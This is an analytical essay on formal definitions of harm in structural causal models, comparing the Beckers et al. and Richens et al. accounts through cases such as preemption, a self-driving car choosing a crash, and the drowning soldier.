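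The simpler definition can count an action as harmful when it is not, even if the default outcome is achievable. Suppose Barney has a painful disease. Taking Pill A on Monday and Pill B on Tuesday would cure him completely, Pill A alone would cure him partially, and without Pill A he would not be cured. Because he is misinformed about the pills, he takes only Pill A. If the default is a complete cure, taking Pill A caused an outcome below the default, so the simpler definition counts it as a harm. But he would have been worse off without Pill A, so H2 does not hold and taking it did not harm him. Under the same conditions, skipping Pill B did harm him, because skipping it rather than taking it caused a partial cure rather than a complete one.

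The definition needs a default because H2 alone would count people as harming someone whenever they could have done more for that person, which is Bradley's problem of omission. In his example, a man decides to keep a present instead of giving it away. H1 rules out harm here if the default is the intended recipient's life without the present.

Philosophers and researchers dispute both where to set the default level and whether harm should depend on one at all. Beckers and colleagues consider room for disagreement about the level an advantage. For example, two people may disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life. Under this definition, they can agree about all the causal facts and disagree only about the default level, d.

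### What the definition takes from Bontly

H2 is close to an account that Thomas Bontly published in 2016. As Carlson and Johansson (2019) set it out in *Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem*, an action harms a person to some extent if performing it rather than some alternative causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the first makes her worse off than the second would have. Unless the speaker names the alternatives, they are the actions we are willing to take seriously in the context. An action is harmful overall if its harms to the person exceed its benefits to her. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and causation*, had also used work on causation to develop a contrastive account of harm.

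Bontly wanted to solve Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose our community chooses a risky energy policy, and two hundred years later this leads to a catastrophe that kills a man called Mike. Under a safe policy, different people would have been born, so Mike would never have existed. Bontly argues that our choice harms Mike because it causes a catastrophe without which he would have been better off, and that our choice does not benefit him because he has no level of well-being in a world where he never exists.

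Carlson and Johansson accept that the account implies harm to Mike but reply that it also implies benefits. Our choice caused Mike to own a sailboat, and he would have been worse off without it. The same is true of his good job and happy marriage. Since his life is worth living on the whole, the benefits exceed the harm, so Bontly has not explained in terms of harm why the risky policy was wrong.

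Beckers and colleagues replaced Bontly's states of affairs with outcomes that have utilities, and added a formal definition of causation, the default, and the optional third condition. They allow a comparison with any action in the model, so context matters only while the model is being built.

With these changes, the definition does not add up separate harms and benefits in Mike's case, because the catastrophe and the sailboat belong to a single outcome. It can still imply that the policy harmed him. If the model has a separate variable for whether Mike is born, we can hold it at its actual value, switch to the safe policy, and obtain an outcome in which he lives to old age. With a normal lifespan as the default, H1 and H2 both hold. But H3 compares his actual life with what would really have happened under the safe policy, which is that he would never have been born. Determining whether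 the harm was strict therefore requires assigning a utility to never existing, which Bontly's argument was designed to avoid.

### The amount of harm

To measure harm, Beckers and colleagues first calculate it relative to one alternative:

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The harm relative to an alternative outcome is the lower of the default and that outcome's utility, minus the utility of the actual outcome. A negative result counts as zero. The harm of the action is the largest of these values over all the alternatives x′ and o′ for which X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′. If there are no such alternatives, the harm is zero. The harm of the action is positive exactly when H1 and H2 hold.

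In one example, Alice's restaurant bill comes to $100. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and the default is 0.2 because a 20% tip is customary. The restaurant accepts only cash tips, there is no cash machine nearby, and Alice has $5 in her wallet. If she leaves all $5, no available alternative is better for the waiter, so the harm is zero even though the tip is far below 20%. If she leaves $1, the best alternative is $5, and the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04.

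Now suppose she has $30. The best alternative to a small tip is worth 0.3 to the waiter, but the formula counts only the part up to the default. The harm of a $1 tip is now min(0.2, 0.3) − 0.01 = 0.19. More generally:

| Tip | Harm with $5 in the wallet | Harm with $30 in the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| $5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| $15 | not possible | 0.05 |
| $20 | not possible | 0 |
| $30 | not possible | 0 |

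A $5 tip is $15 less than the customary $20 in both cases, but Alice could have tipped more only when she had $30 in her wallet. The bottom rows show how minimising harm differs from maximising utility. Alice would have to empty her wallet to maximise the waiter's utility, whereas any tip of $20 or more avoids harm.

In an appendix proof, Beckers and colleagues place the closing bracket differently than in their main definition and write min(d, u(o′) − u(o)), which would limit the size of the loss instead of the level from which to measure it. With $30 in the wallet, the harm of a $15 tip would then be 0.15 instead of 0.05, and even a $20 tip would count as a harm of 0.1. This contradicts their own treatment of the example, so the version in the main definition must be the intended one.

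### How hard harm is to compute

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether the action was an actual cause. A DP problem combines an NP question, where a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence, with a co-NP question, where a "no" is quick to check given the right evidence. Here the NP question is whether some alternative action and contingency satisfy the conditions, and the co-NP question is whether the cause is minimal, which a smaller cause would disprove. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Calculating the amount of harm is complete for a related class, FP^NP[log n]. An algorithm can find the amount by binary search, but it has to answer an NP question at every step.

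In the worst case, the computation is therefore likely to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. It appears to be even harder under the earlier versions of the definition of causation. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) showed that the 2005 version is complete for D₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above DP in the same family.

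This problem is more serious for larger models. With a single action variable, a program can check every alternative action against every set of other variables it might hold fixed. A computer can easily handle five alternatives and 20 other variables, which require about 5 million checks. With 60 other variables, the number is about 6 quintillion. In 2022, Beckers and colleagues expected models of harm to have few variables with few possible values. In the 2024 version, they made the weaker claim that this would be true of many applications, and suggested that policymakers could simplify larger models. They later added that the but-for test, which requires no search for a contingency, often suffices.

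The definition assumes that every variable in the model, apart from the background factors, has finitely many values. One could object that this leaves out continuous quantities that many machines control, such as speeds and doses. In an example about how fast driverless cars should go, Beckers and colleagues allow only two speeds and remark that a more realistic model would use a continuous variable. By contrast, the formula of Richens and colleagues also works for continuous quantities, such as the dose of aripiprazole.

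The objection is weaker than it seems. A contingency holds variables only at their actual values, so a continuous distance or temperature adds no more to the search than a variable with two values. The difficulty arises when the action is continuous, because it must then be compared with infinitely many alternatives. A program could still approximate the answer by testing a grid of speeds, but the complexity theorems would not cover the continuous model.

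Simplifying a model carries a different risk, because it can change the answer. Suppose we remove the two variables for whose rock hits the bottle, so that the bottle shatters if either child throws. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's throw still shatters the bottle, and no remaining variable can be held fixed to make her throw matter. The only actual cause is then the two throws together. If the rocks were thrown at a person, Suzy's throw would count as harming the victim in the larger model, but neither throw would count as harmful by itself in the smaller one.

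## An outcome that would have happened anyway

In Bradley's main example of preemption, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A moment later, a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. Without the heart attack he would have died at almost the same time, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley finds this hard to believe, and thinks the cannonball has no bearing on whether the heart attack was harmful.

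Under the CCA, the cannonball did not harm Batman either, because he was already dead when it struck and it made him no worse off. The CCA therefore implies that no single event harmed Batman, even though he lost the rest of his life. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, quotes the philosopher Neil Feit, who calls such results "disastrous". The CCA gives the same result when two bullets hit a man at once and either alone would have killed him.

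Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. One of two neighboring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone considers only the refugees' expected utility and bombs the suspected camp, which turns out to be theirs. They would have died whether or not it dropped the bomb, so a program that measured harm by the CCA would assign the bombing zero harm.

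### Repairs to the counterfactual account

Hanna accepts that the heart attack was not harmful overall but argues that it was harmful pro tanto, that is, in one respect. Bradley once proposed that an event is harmful in this sense if it is bad for the person in itself, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. A painful heart attack qualifies. But a painless one would seem harmful too, and it would prevent nothing good, since the cannonball was already on its way. Hanna therefore suggests that an event also qualifies if it belongs to a group of events that together meet one of these three conditions. A painless heart attack would then count, because it and the cannonball would together deprive Batman of his future.

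Whether the heart attack was harmful overall then depends on how much it hurt. If the cannonball would have hurt more, the heart attack may even have benefited him. Bradley grants that this is somewhat plausible, because a man who knew he was about to die either way would probably not care which event killed him.

He thinks the defence fails in a case that Alastair Norcross devised. Bobby Knight flies into a rage and chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without the techniques he learned there he would have dismembered Phil. The CCA implies that the choking benefited Phil. As Bradley points out, people could then make their attacks count as benefits by becoming so violent that they would otherwise have done something much worse.

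Hanna accepts this verdict if Knight has lost control of himself, but not if he acts freely. For free acts, Hanna compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of the same type, and classifies acts by the agent's most fundamental intentions. Choking and dismembering are both attempts to hurt Phil, so the right comparison is with a world where Knight doesn't try to hurt him. Immerman replies with a case in which Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If Knight had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to make him a better person with the bat, which would have been even worse for Phil than choking. Under the revised test, the choking then does Phil no overall harm. The revision also leaves the verdict on the heart attack unchanged, since a heart attack is not a free act.

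The idea of harm by a group goes back to a suggestion by Parfit, and Feit developed the best-known version. On Feit's account, several events together harm a person if they are the smallest group of events such that she would have been better off had none of them occurred. This allows him to keep the CCA for single events. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that his version and a later one by Magnus Jedenheim Edling are both fatally flawed, and they doubt that any appeal to joint harm will solve the problem. Feit's account does not help with Knight, who acts alone, and Hanna notes that it still counts the choking as beneficial overall. It also attributes Batman's death to a pair of events without determining how much of the harm belongs to each. Immerman raises this question about harmful groups of actions and leaves it open, but an investigator would need an answer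 to determine how much harm the drone did.

Immerman changes the comparison instead. On the "worse than nothing" account, you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Phil would have been better off if Knight had done nothing, so the choking harmed him, regardless of what Knight might otherwise have done with a baseball bat. Immerman suggests extending the account to natural events by asking what would have happened if the event had done nothing to the person. But if the heart attack had done nothing to Batman, the cannonball would have killed him, so the extended account still counts the heart attack as harmless.

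Immerman accepts a similar result for people. Two rival gangsters have orders to kill a politician, and the first does so knowing that the second otherwise would. The account implies that this killing did not harm the politician. To defend the account, Immerman describes someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the way of one car and unknowingly into the path of another, which kills her. She would have died anyway, and the push does not seem to have harmed her. Immerman finds it hard to see why one of these deaths should count as a harm and not the other.

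Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that the account fails when someone does two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If Alexander had done nothing to him, Brian would have escaped the kick and been better off, so the account implies that the singing harmed him. If the kick is softer and the song more enjoyable, the account implies that the kick was harmless. The ordinary CCA gets both cases right. Johansson and Risberg also consider a revision that compares doing only the act in question with doing nothing. This revision gets both cases right too, but when a woman injects someone with two chemicals that cause great pleasure together and great pain separately, it wrongly counts each injection as a harm.

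In a 2019 article that Immerman quotes, the same two philosophers reviewed earlier repairs and found that preemption kept causing problems. They took this to suggest "abandonment of the counterfactual account, and not further modification". Others are less pessimistic. Thieme argues that the CCA goes wrong because it judges every act by the same criterion, although only some acts bear directly on the questions a situation raises about a person's interests. Adam Wingårdh, whose abstract appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), has a different objection to counterfactual accounts but still calls them dominant and thinks counterexamples from special cases have limited force.

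These repairs would be difficult to program even if they succeeded. Someone would have to decide which of Knight's intentions is fundamental, or what it means for a heart attack to do nothing. Both formal proposals start from the fact that theories of causation face the same problem. The philosopher David Lewis used cases of preemption to argue that one event can cause another even if the second would have happened without the first, and researchers have since developed ways to represent such cases in equations.

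### Holding a fact in place

The model that Beckers and colleagues use for Batman has five variables, each either 1 or 0:

- H is 1 if Batman has a heart attack.
- C is 1 if the cannonball hits him.
- S is 1 if his heart stops. Its equation is S = H.
- K is 1 if the cannonball kills him, which requires that C = 1 and S = 0.
- D is 1 if he dies, which happens if S = 1 or K = 1.

The actual values are in the first row of this table. The other rows change one event and recompute the rest.

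| | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, with K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cannonball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the cannonball kills Batman, so the heart attack is not a but-for cause of his death. In the third row, K keeps its actual value, meaning the cannonball does not kill him, and he survives. This makes the heart attack an actual cause of his death. If life has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0 and the default utility is 1, both conditions for harm hold and the amount of harm is 1. The heart attack also strictly harms him, since without it he would have been equally badly off, not worse off.

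Under this definition, the cannonball does not harm him, because removing it leaves S at 1 and he dies whether or not we also hold K or S at its actual value. Only the heart attack counts as harming him, a result that neither the CCA nor the appeal to joint harm could give.

This result depends on including K and S, just as the verdict on Suzy's throw depended on the variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Beckers and colleagues mention an alternative model with separate variables for whether Batman is alive at each moment. They accept that people can argue about such choices, but they think a dispute about harm can't begin until someone has made the causal structure explicit.

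### Blocking a path

Richens and colleagues solve the problem with path-specific harm. They draw a causal model as a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. The user chooses a set of arrows, g, along which a change in the action may travel. The definition is the same as before except for the counterfactual outcome:

h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_g(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

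Here Y_g(ā) is the outcome when the default action takes effect only through the arrows in g. We calculate it as before, except that when we switch to the default action and recompute each variable, we use the cause's new value for arrows in g and its actual value for all other arrows.

In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob and E be 1 if Eve does, so that E = 1 − A. Let B be 1 if Bob still has his clubs, which requires A = 0 and E = 0. (The published equation for B is missing a pair of brackets. Read from left to right, it would give B = 1 when Eve steals the clubs.) Bob's utility equals B, and the default is that Alice does not rob him.

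In the actual case, A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. Switching to A = 0 gives a different answer depending on which arrows are open:

| Path left open | E | B | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (total harm) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From Alice to Bob (direct harm) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From Alice through Eve to Bob (indirect harm) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When both paths are open and Alice does not rob Bob, Eve takes his clubs instead. When the arrow from A to E is blocked, Eve behaves as though Alice had robbed him, so she stays away and Bob keeps his clubs. The direct harm is therefore 1. In the last row, Eve responds to the change in A, but the equation for B still uses the actual value A = 1, so Bob loses his clubs.

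The direct and indirect harms do not add up to the total harm. Theorem 1 does not carry over either, because benefit minus harm equals the gain in utility only when every path is open. Alice's robbery has a direct harm of 1 and no direct benefit, so benefit minus harm is −1, although Bob has the same utility whether or not she robs him. A harm-averse agent that used path-specific harm would therefore not just be giving extra weight to one part of expected utility.

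The same method works for Batman. If no heart attack is the default and the arrow from S to K is blocked, K stays at 0 and he survives. Beckers and colleagues observe that a suitable choice of paths can imitate the effect of holding variables at their actual values, but they are unsure whether it always can. A variable with one incoming arrow blocked can still respond to its other causes, which a variable held fixed cannot do.

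### Choosing the paths

The two methods differ mainly in who selects what stays the same. The default-utility definition requires a search through every contingency, while the path-specific definition lets the user pick the paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this choice gives the modeller an "extra degree of freedom to tailor the results". For example, Alice's lawyer could calculate the total harm and report 0, while Bob's lawyer could block one arrow and report 1.

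Richens and colleagues reply that both figures are correct and measure different things. One measures what Alice's act did to Bob by itself, and the other measures what difference it made once everyone else had responded. They cite psychological research in which people attributed harm more readily to an agent who caused it directly than to one who caused it as a side effect. They also deny that they introduced path-specific harm to make up for the limits of but-for dependence. Statisticians already calculate path-specific effects, and the definition of such an effect doesn't specify how to choose a path.

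In one example, the choice of path is easy to justify. A trial gives some participants a drug and the others extra care. The extra care hides part of the drug's benefit, so anyone measuring the drug's own effect should block the path through the care.

Richens and colleagues offer some guidance for the robbery. To find the harm that an act does in itself, they block the paths that run through other people's actions. This gives the expected answer for Alice, but it would not work as a general rule. The treatment-recommending program in the earlier example affects patients only through the doctor. Blocking that path would make the harm of every recommendation zero, even one to give a lethal dose. The guidance also gives no reason to block an arrow in Batman's case, since the cannonball was already in flight and nobody had to respond to his heart attack.

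### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues also argue that the automatic search for a contingency finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer, who has a duty to help if he can, stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer does not attempt a rescue, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

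Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and let F₁ and F₂ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire. Then F₁ = R and F₂ = 1 − R. The soldier lives only if R = 1, F₁ = 0 and F₂ = 0. In the actual case, R = 0, F₁ = 0 and F₂ = 1.

If we set R to 1, the first sharpshooter fires and the soldier dies, so the officer's decision made no difference. But if we also hold F₁ at its actual value of 0, the first sharpshooter doesn't fire, the second holds fire because a rescue is under way, and the soldier lives. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death and, with survival as the default utility, it harmed the soldier. It also counts as strict harm, because a rescue attempt would have ended equally badly rather than worse.

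The path-specific definition gives four possible answers when the default is a rescue:

| Arrows blocked | F₁ | F₂ | Soldier | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | dies | 0 |
| R to F₁ | 0 | 0 | lives | 1 |
| R to F₂ | 1 | 1 | dies | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | dies | 0 |

The officer harms the soldier only in the second row, where one sharpshooter responds to the rescue and the other doesn't. Richens and colleagues see no reason to consider that combination. They compare the search for contingencies to calculating harm for every set of paths and taking the largest result. In their view, causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

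Their equations contain a mistake that affects the example. Because the soldier dies whenever R = 0, removing the second sharpshooter's bullet never saves him, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The default-utility definition would therefore imply that the officer harmed the soldier but the second sharpshooter did not. We can correct this by adding one variable for whether a bullet kills the soldier and another for whether he drowns, which he does only if nobody rescues him and no bullet kills him first. If we then hold fixed that he did not drown, removing the second bullet saves him, so the second sharpshooter harmed him under the definition. The officer still counts as harming him too, so the objection still holds.

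Richens and colleagues also object that the soldier could never really have survived. This objection is too broad, because it also applies to Bob, who could never really have kept his clubs. Eve would have taken them if Alice had not, and the calculation of direct harm leaves out her response just as the contingency leaves out the first sharpshooter's. The officer's case differs because his decision only determines which of two people kills the soldier, whereas Alice takes the clubs herself.

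### One structure, two verdicts

Beckers and colleagues regard the drowning soldier as a more complicated version of their case of the officer with one loyal soldier and one spy. In the 2024 version of their paper, they concede that some cases share a causal structure even though we judge causation in them differently. Let G be 1 if the officer gives the order to shoot and 0 if not. The loyal soldier shoots if G = 1, the spy shoots if G = 0, and the victim dies if either of them shoots. Swapping the two values of G and the names of the two soldiers leaves the equations unchanged. A definition based only on these equations and the victim's utilities must therefore treat giving the order and staying silent alike, although only the order seems to cause the death.

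The default-action definition can treat an officer who stays silent differently from one who gives the order. If silence is the default, an officer who stays silent does no harm, whichever paths are open, because he has taken the default action. For an officer who gives the order, the total harm is 0, because the spy would have shot the victim if the officer had stayed silent. Blocking only the arrow to the spy raises the harm to 1.

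But blocking the paths through both soldiers reduces the measured harm to 0 again, because the loyal soldier then shoots as if he had received the order, and the victim still dies. Leaving out paths through other people gave the expected answers for Alice and for the officer at the river, but here it implies that an officer who ordered a killing did no harm. To get the opposite result, the modeller has to let the loyal soldier respond to the change while the spy does not, and Richens and colleagues provide no rule that requires this choice.

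## Harm that prevents something worse

In cases of preemption, the victim would have been just as badly off without the harmful event. In other cases, such as Knight's choking of Phil, the victim would have been worse off without it, so the CCA counts the act as a benefit. Carlson gives a simpler example, a punch that spares its victim a worse blow from a baseball bat. But the same comparison seems right when a surgeon amputates a leg to stop a fatal infection.

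Johansson and Risberg argue in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that the natural way for the CCA to explain "harmful in one respect" is that the person would have been better off in some respect without the event. If the bat would have been worse in every respect, the punch does not meet this condition, so on this reading the CCA cannot call the punch harmful even in one respect.

### The car and the fence

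Beckers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. They cite a recommendation by two British law commissions that manufacturers, not drivers, should be legally responsible when such cars crash. The driver does not have to watch the road. If he needs to take over, the car alerts him and gives him ten seconds to do so.

In their example, a car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit within eight seconds. Ten seconds' notice is impossible, so the system steers into the safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured both Bob and the other driver much more severely. The model has five variables:

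- C is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead.
- F is 1 if the system steers into the fence. Its equation is F = C.
- FH is 1 if the car hits the fence. Its equation is FH = F.
- CH is 1 if the car hits the stationary car, which requires that C = 1 and FH = 0.
- O is Bob's outcome and also his utility. It is 1 if his car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

| | F | FH | CH | O |
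|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No steering | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No steering, with CH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the default utility is 1, the level at which Bob is unhurt. H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 holds because, as the third row shows, Bob escapes injury if we keep CH at its actual value and remove the steering. The system therefore harmed him. But H3 depends on what would really have happened without the steering. The second row shows that Bob would have been worse off, with a utility of 0, so the system did not strictly harm him.

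Beckers and colleagues point out that when an action harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. The manufacturer can therefore admit that its policy harmed Bob and still argue that the policy was justified.

H3 does this by restoring the CCA's comparison. Beckers and colleagues show that strict harm and the CCA agree about a pair of actions if the outcome's utility is below the default and the alternative would have led to a different utility. Richens and colleagues go further and describe strict harm as essentially their own measure, maximised over all default actions and cut off at a default utility. This description fits the car example but not ties. For example, Batman's heart attack strictly harmed him, although its total harm is zero whichever action is the default.

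The later formula for the amount of harm omits H3, so it ignores the worse crash that steering into the fence prevents and gives steering a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing would also have a harm of 0.5, because Bob would end up with a utility of 0 instead of the 0.5 he would have after hitting the fence. A car that only minimised this quantity could choose either crash. If the fence injury were a little worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would have a harm of 0.6 and doing nothing a harm of 0.4, so the car would drive into the stationary vehicle. Accepting a small injury to avoid a large one is routine in surgery and is what we want from a car in an emergency, so harm and strict harm may differ more often than Beckers and colleagues think.

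### Who draws up the list of options

Bob claims that if the system had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the stationary car and returned to his own lane unhurt. Beckers and colleagues represent this by letting F take a third value, 2, for alerting Bob. If he is right about his driving, O would have been 1 if F had been 2, without holding any other variable fixed. All three conditions now hold, so the system strictly harmed him, although the crash and the injury are the same as before.

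Part of this disagreement is factual. If Bob would have needed the full ten seconds, F = 2 leads to the severe crash, and adding it to the model does not produce strict harm. A driving simulator could provide evidence about that. It is harder to say whether alerting him belongs on the list at all, because the manufacturer had restricted the system to doing nothing or hitting the fence. (Neither version of the model includes braking.)

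The definition requires only one alternative that satisfies the conditions. If nothing else in the model changes, a longer list of alternatives can therefore create a finding of strict harm but never remove one. Manufacturers have a reason to argue for short lists and injured drivers for long ones. If the list contained only what the software allows, a manufacturer could protect itself by removing a safer option from the software. An investigator could avoid this by treating the software's design as the action, since the manufacturer could have included an alert even if the finished car could not give one.

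In a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, accidentally breaking it. Shiffrin thinks the rescue harmed Betty because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm. Beckers and colleagues reply that the modeller must decide whether a gentler rescue was possible. If it wasn't, they conclude that Veronica did no harm. If it was, she harmed Betty when the default is survival with an unbroken arm, but not when the default is drowning. They find drowning a defensible default, since getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

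Their verdict for the case without a gentler rescue is hard to reconcile with their verdict on the car. Their model of the rescue has only two outcomes, drowning and being saved. If we describe the river in as much detail as the road, with the broken arm in place of the fence injury and drowning in place of the severe crash, the equations are identical to the car's. We can then hold fixed that Betty did not drown, remove the rescue, and get an outcome in which she is safe with her arm intact. If that outcome is the default, Veronica harmed her, though not strictly. The verdict therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes, as well as on which actions the modeller lists.

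Norcross would give up the search for a correct list. According to *Some Acts Really Harm*, which defends the standard account against him, he holds that the basic facts are only comparisons, for example that one act leads to a worse world than a second and a better world than a third. This would mean that hitting the fence was better for Bob than doing nothing and worse than a successful alert, and that no further fact settles whether it harmed him. A court hearing Bob's claim would still have to decide which comparison counts.

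### The thief and the mercy shot

Richens and colleagues present two stories with the same equations. In the first, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are stalking him in a marketplace. Alice notices Eve, the more effective thief, and steals $1 first. Eve was going to take both dollars, but she can't rob Bob once someone else has, so she leaves him alone. In the second story, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her but has a clear line of sight to Bob, and she shoots him, killing him painlessly.

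Most people would say the thief harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues report that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg consider the shot harmless because it spared Bob a worse death.

The equations are also those of the car, with Eve in place of the stationary vehicle and Alice's act in place of the fence. Bob's utility is 2 if neither woman does anything to him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. The default is that Alice does nothing. In both stories, the calculation gives:

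| | Does Eve act? | Bob's utility without Alice's act | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Direct harm, with the path through Eve blocked | no | 2 | 1 |

As with the stolen golf clubs, Richens and colleagues regard both figures as correct answers to different questions. They choose the direct harm for the robbery. For the shooting, they choose the total harm, because Alice fired to prevent what Eve would have done. They accept that the shot had a direct harm of 1, and that this is the right figure for someone asking whether shooting a person is harmful in itself. Using either figure for both stories would give the wrong answer in one of them.

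Richens and colleagues use Alice's reason for acting to explain why we ask about the direct harm in the marketplace and the total harm at the scene of the torture, but that reason plays no part in the calculation. The closest thing to it in the model is the equation A = E, which means that Alice acts only if Eve is present. This suits the shooter. The thief was already stalking Bob and would presumably have robbed him even if Eve had stayed at home, so her equation should arguably be A = 1. But correcting it would not change the direct or the total harm, since both calculations replace the equation for A with the default action.

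Whether Alice's act depends on Eve can't be the whole explanation. A thief who normally leaves Bob alone might rob him only because she can't bear to see her rival Eve get the money. Her act depends on Eve, just as the shooter's does, yet she still seems to have harmed Bob. She differs from the shooter in her motive.

Beckers and colleagues object that this confuses harm with blame. They treat harm as morally neutral, so a forest fire can cause harm in the same sense as a person can, and they cite the mercy shot as a case where Richens and colleagues use morality to defend a judgement about harm. If the default is that Bob is unhurt or keeps both dollars, Beckers and colleagues' own definition gives the same verdict for the thief and the shooter as for the car, namely that Alice harmed Bob, but not strictly. The two women can then differ only in whether they were justified. This position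 is consistent, but it does not preserve the judgement that only one of them harmed him.

The list of options may explain more of the difference than causal paths do. The second story rules out a rescue, but the first allows Alice to shout a warning or return the dollar once Eve has gone. If the list includes a warning that would have left Bob with $2, the thief strictly harmed him, whereas the shooter had no comparable option. If the warning is the thief's default, the default-action definition gives the same result with every path open. Someone who thinks the thief harmed Bob even when she had no way to leave him with both dollars needs another explanation, such as his right to his own money.

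A programmer has to choose between direct and total harm in advance, because the choice can change what the system does. Suppose the self-driving car subtracts λ times the harm from Bob's utility, and its default is to do nothing. With total harm, steering into the fence scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0, so the car steers into the fence whatever the value of λ. With direct harm, steering into the fence scores 0.5 − 0.5λ. This is below 0 when λ is greater than 1, so the car then does nothing and hits the stationary vehicle.

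### Many Threats, tear gas and the two pills

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg used several cases to argue against causal accounts of harm, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg call the causal-counterfactual view perhaps the most promising version. On this view, a state is bad for someone if they would have been better off not being in it.

Beckers and colleagues consider one of the cases, Many Threats, essentially the same as the car and the fence. Its inventors judge that it involves no harm and object that the causal-counterfactual view implies that it does. They think a contrastive account like Bontly's gives the right answer, because the action does not cause the actual state rather than a better one. In 2022, Beckers and colleagues replied that they could not reconstruct this reasoning without a definition of causation, and that the causal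 relation does hold under their own definition. In 2024 they said outright that they disagreed.

The third row of the car table supports them about causation, because hitting the fence rather than not hitting it caused a mild injury rather than none. But this sharpens the disagreement about harm, since their definition now implies the verdict that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reject. Only the label "strict" still marks what the critics had in mind.

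In the first tear-gas case, the Joker sprays gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, although he could also have left Batman alone. This is a problem for the CCA, which implies that the Joker did no harm because Batman would otherwise have been worse off. Beckers and colleagues give the action three values, for spraying no eyes, one or two, and compare what the Joker did with every alternative. Leaving Batman alone would have been better for him, so if the default is to be unhurt, the Joker strictly harmed him. The Joker could have chosen this better option, whereas the car could not choose a better one until Bob added the alert.

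They add that the CCA gives the same answer, but this is true only of their translation of the CCA, which also allows a comparison with any available action. The critics were discussing a version that compares an action only with its closest alternative, which for someone as determined as the Joker is spraying both eyes.

The second tear-gas case is aimed at causal accounts. The Joker sprays one of Batman's eyes, having only enough gas for one. The Riddler has his own can and is tempted to join in, but decides against it. If Batman had not had gas in exactly one eye, it would have been because the Riddler had sprayed the other one too. The causal-counterfactual view therefore implies that having gas in exactly one eye is not a bad state for Batman, and that the Joker did not harm him by causing it.

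Beckers and colleagues agree that the Joker harmed Batman. They hold fixed that the Riddler did not spray, remove the Joker's action, and find that both eyes stay clear. They don't need to hold anything fixed, because in the story the Riddler would have left Batman alone if the Joker had not sprayed, so the ordinary but-for test already finds harm. The problem comes from supposing that Batman had not been in a certain state and reasoning backwards to a cause. A structural causal model avoids this by changing the action and working forwards.

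The same diagnosis applies to Barney, who took Pill A without Pill B and was only partially cured. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg take the closest world without a partial cure to be one where he takes both pills and recovers fully. The causal-counterfactual view then implies that Pill A harmed him, and they argue that the contrastive version has the same problem. Beckers and colleagues reply that the comparison should be with what would have happened if he hadn't taken Pill A. In their model, he would have taken Pill B, which does nothing by itself, and stayed ill.

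Working forwards from the action does not resolve every such case. In one from *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Batman is ill and a hundred fans are queuing to treat him, but only one will get to. Each of the first ninety-nine has a pill that would raise him from a very low level of well-being to a mildly negative one. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly better off. The first fan gives him her pill. If she hadn't, the second would have given him an identical one. Johansson and Risberg find it clear that she did not harm him, and use the case against the causal-counterfactual view.

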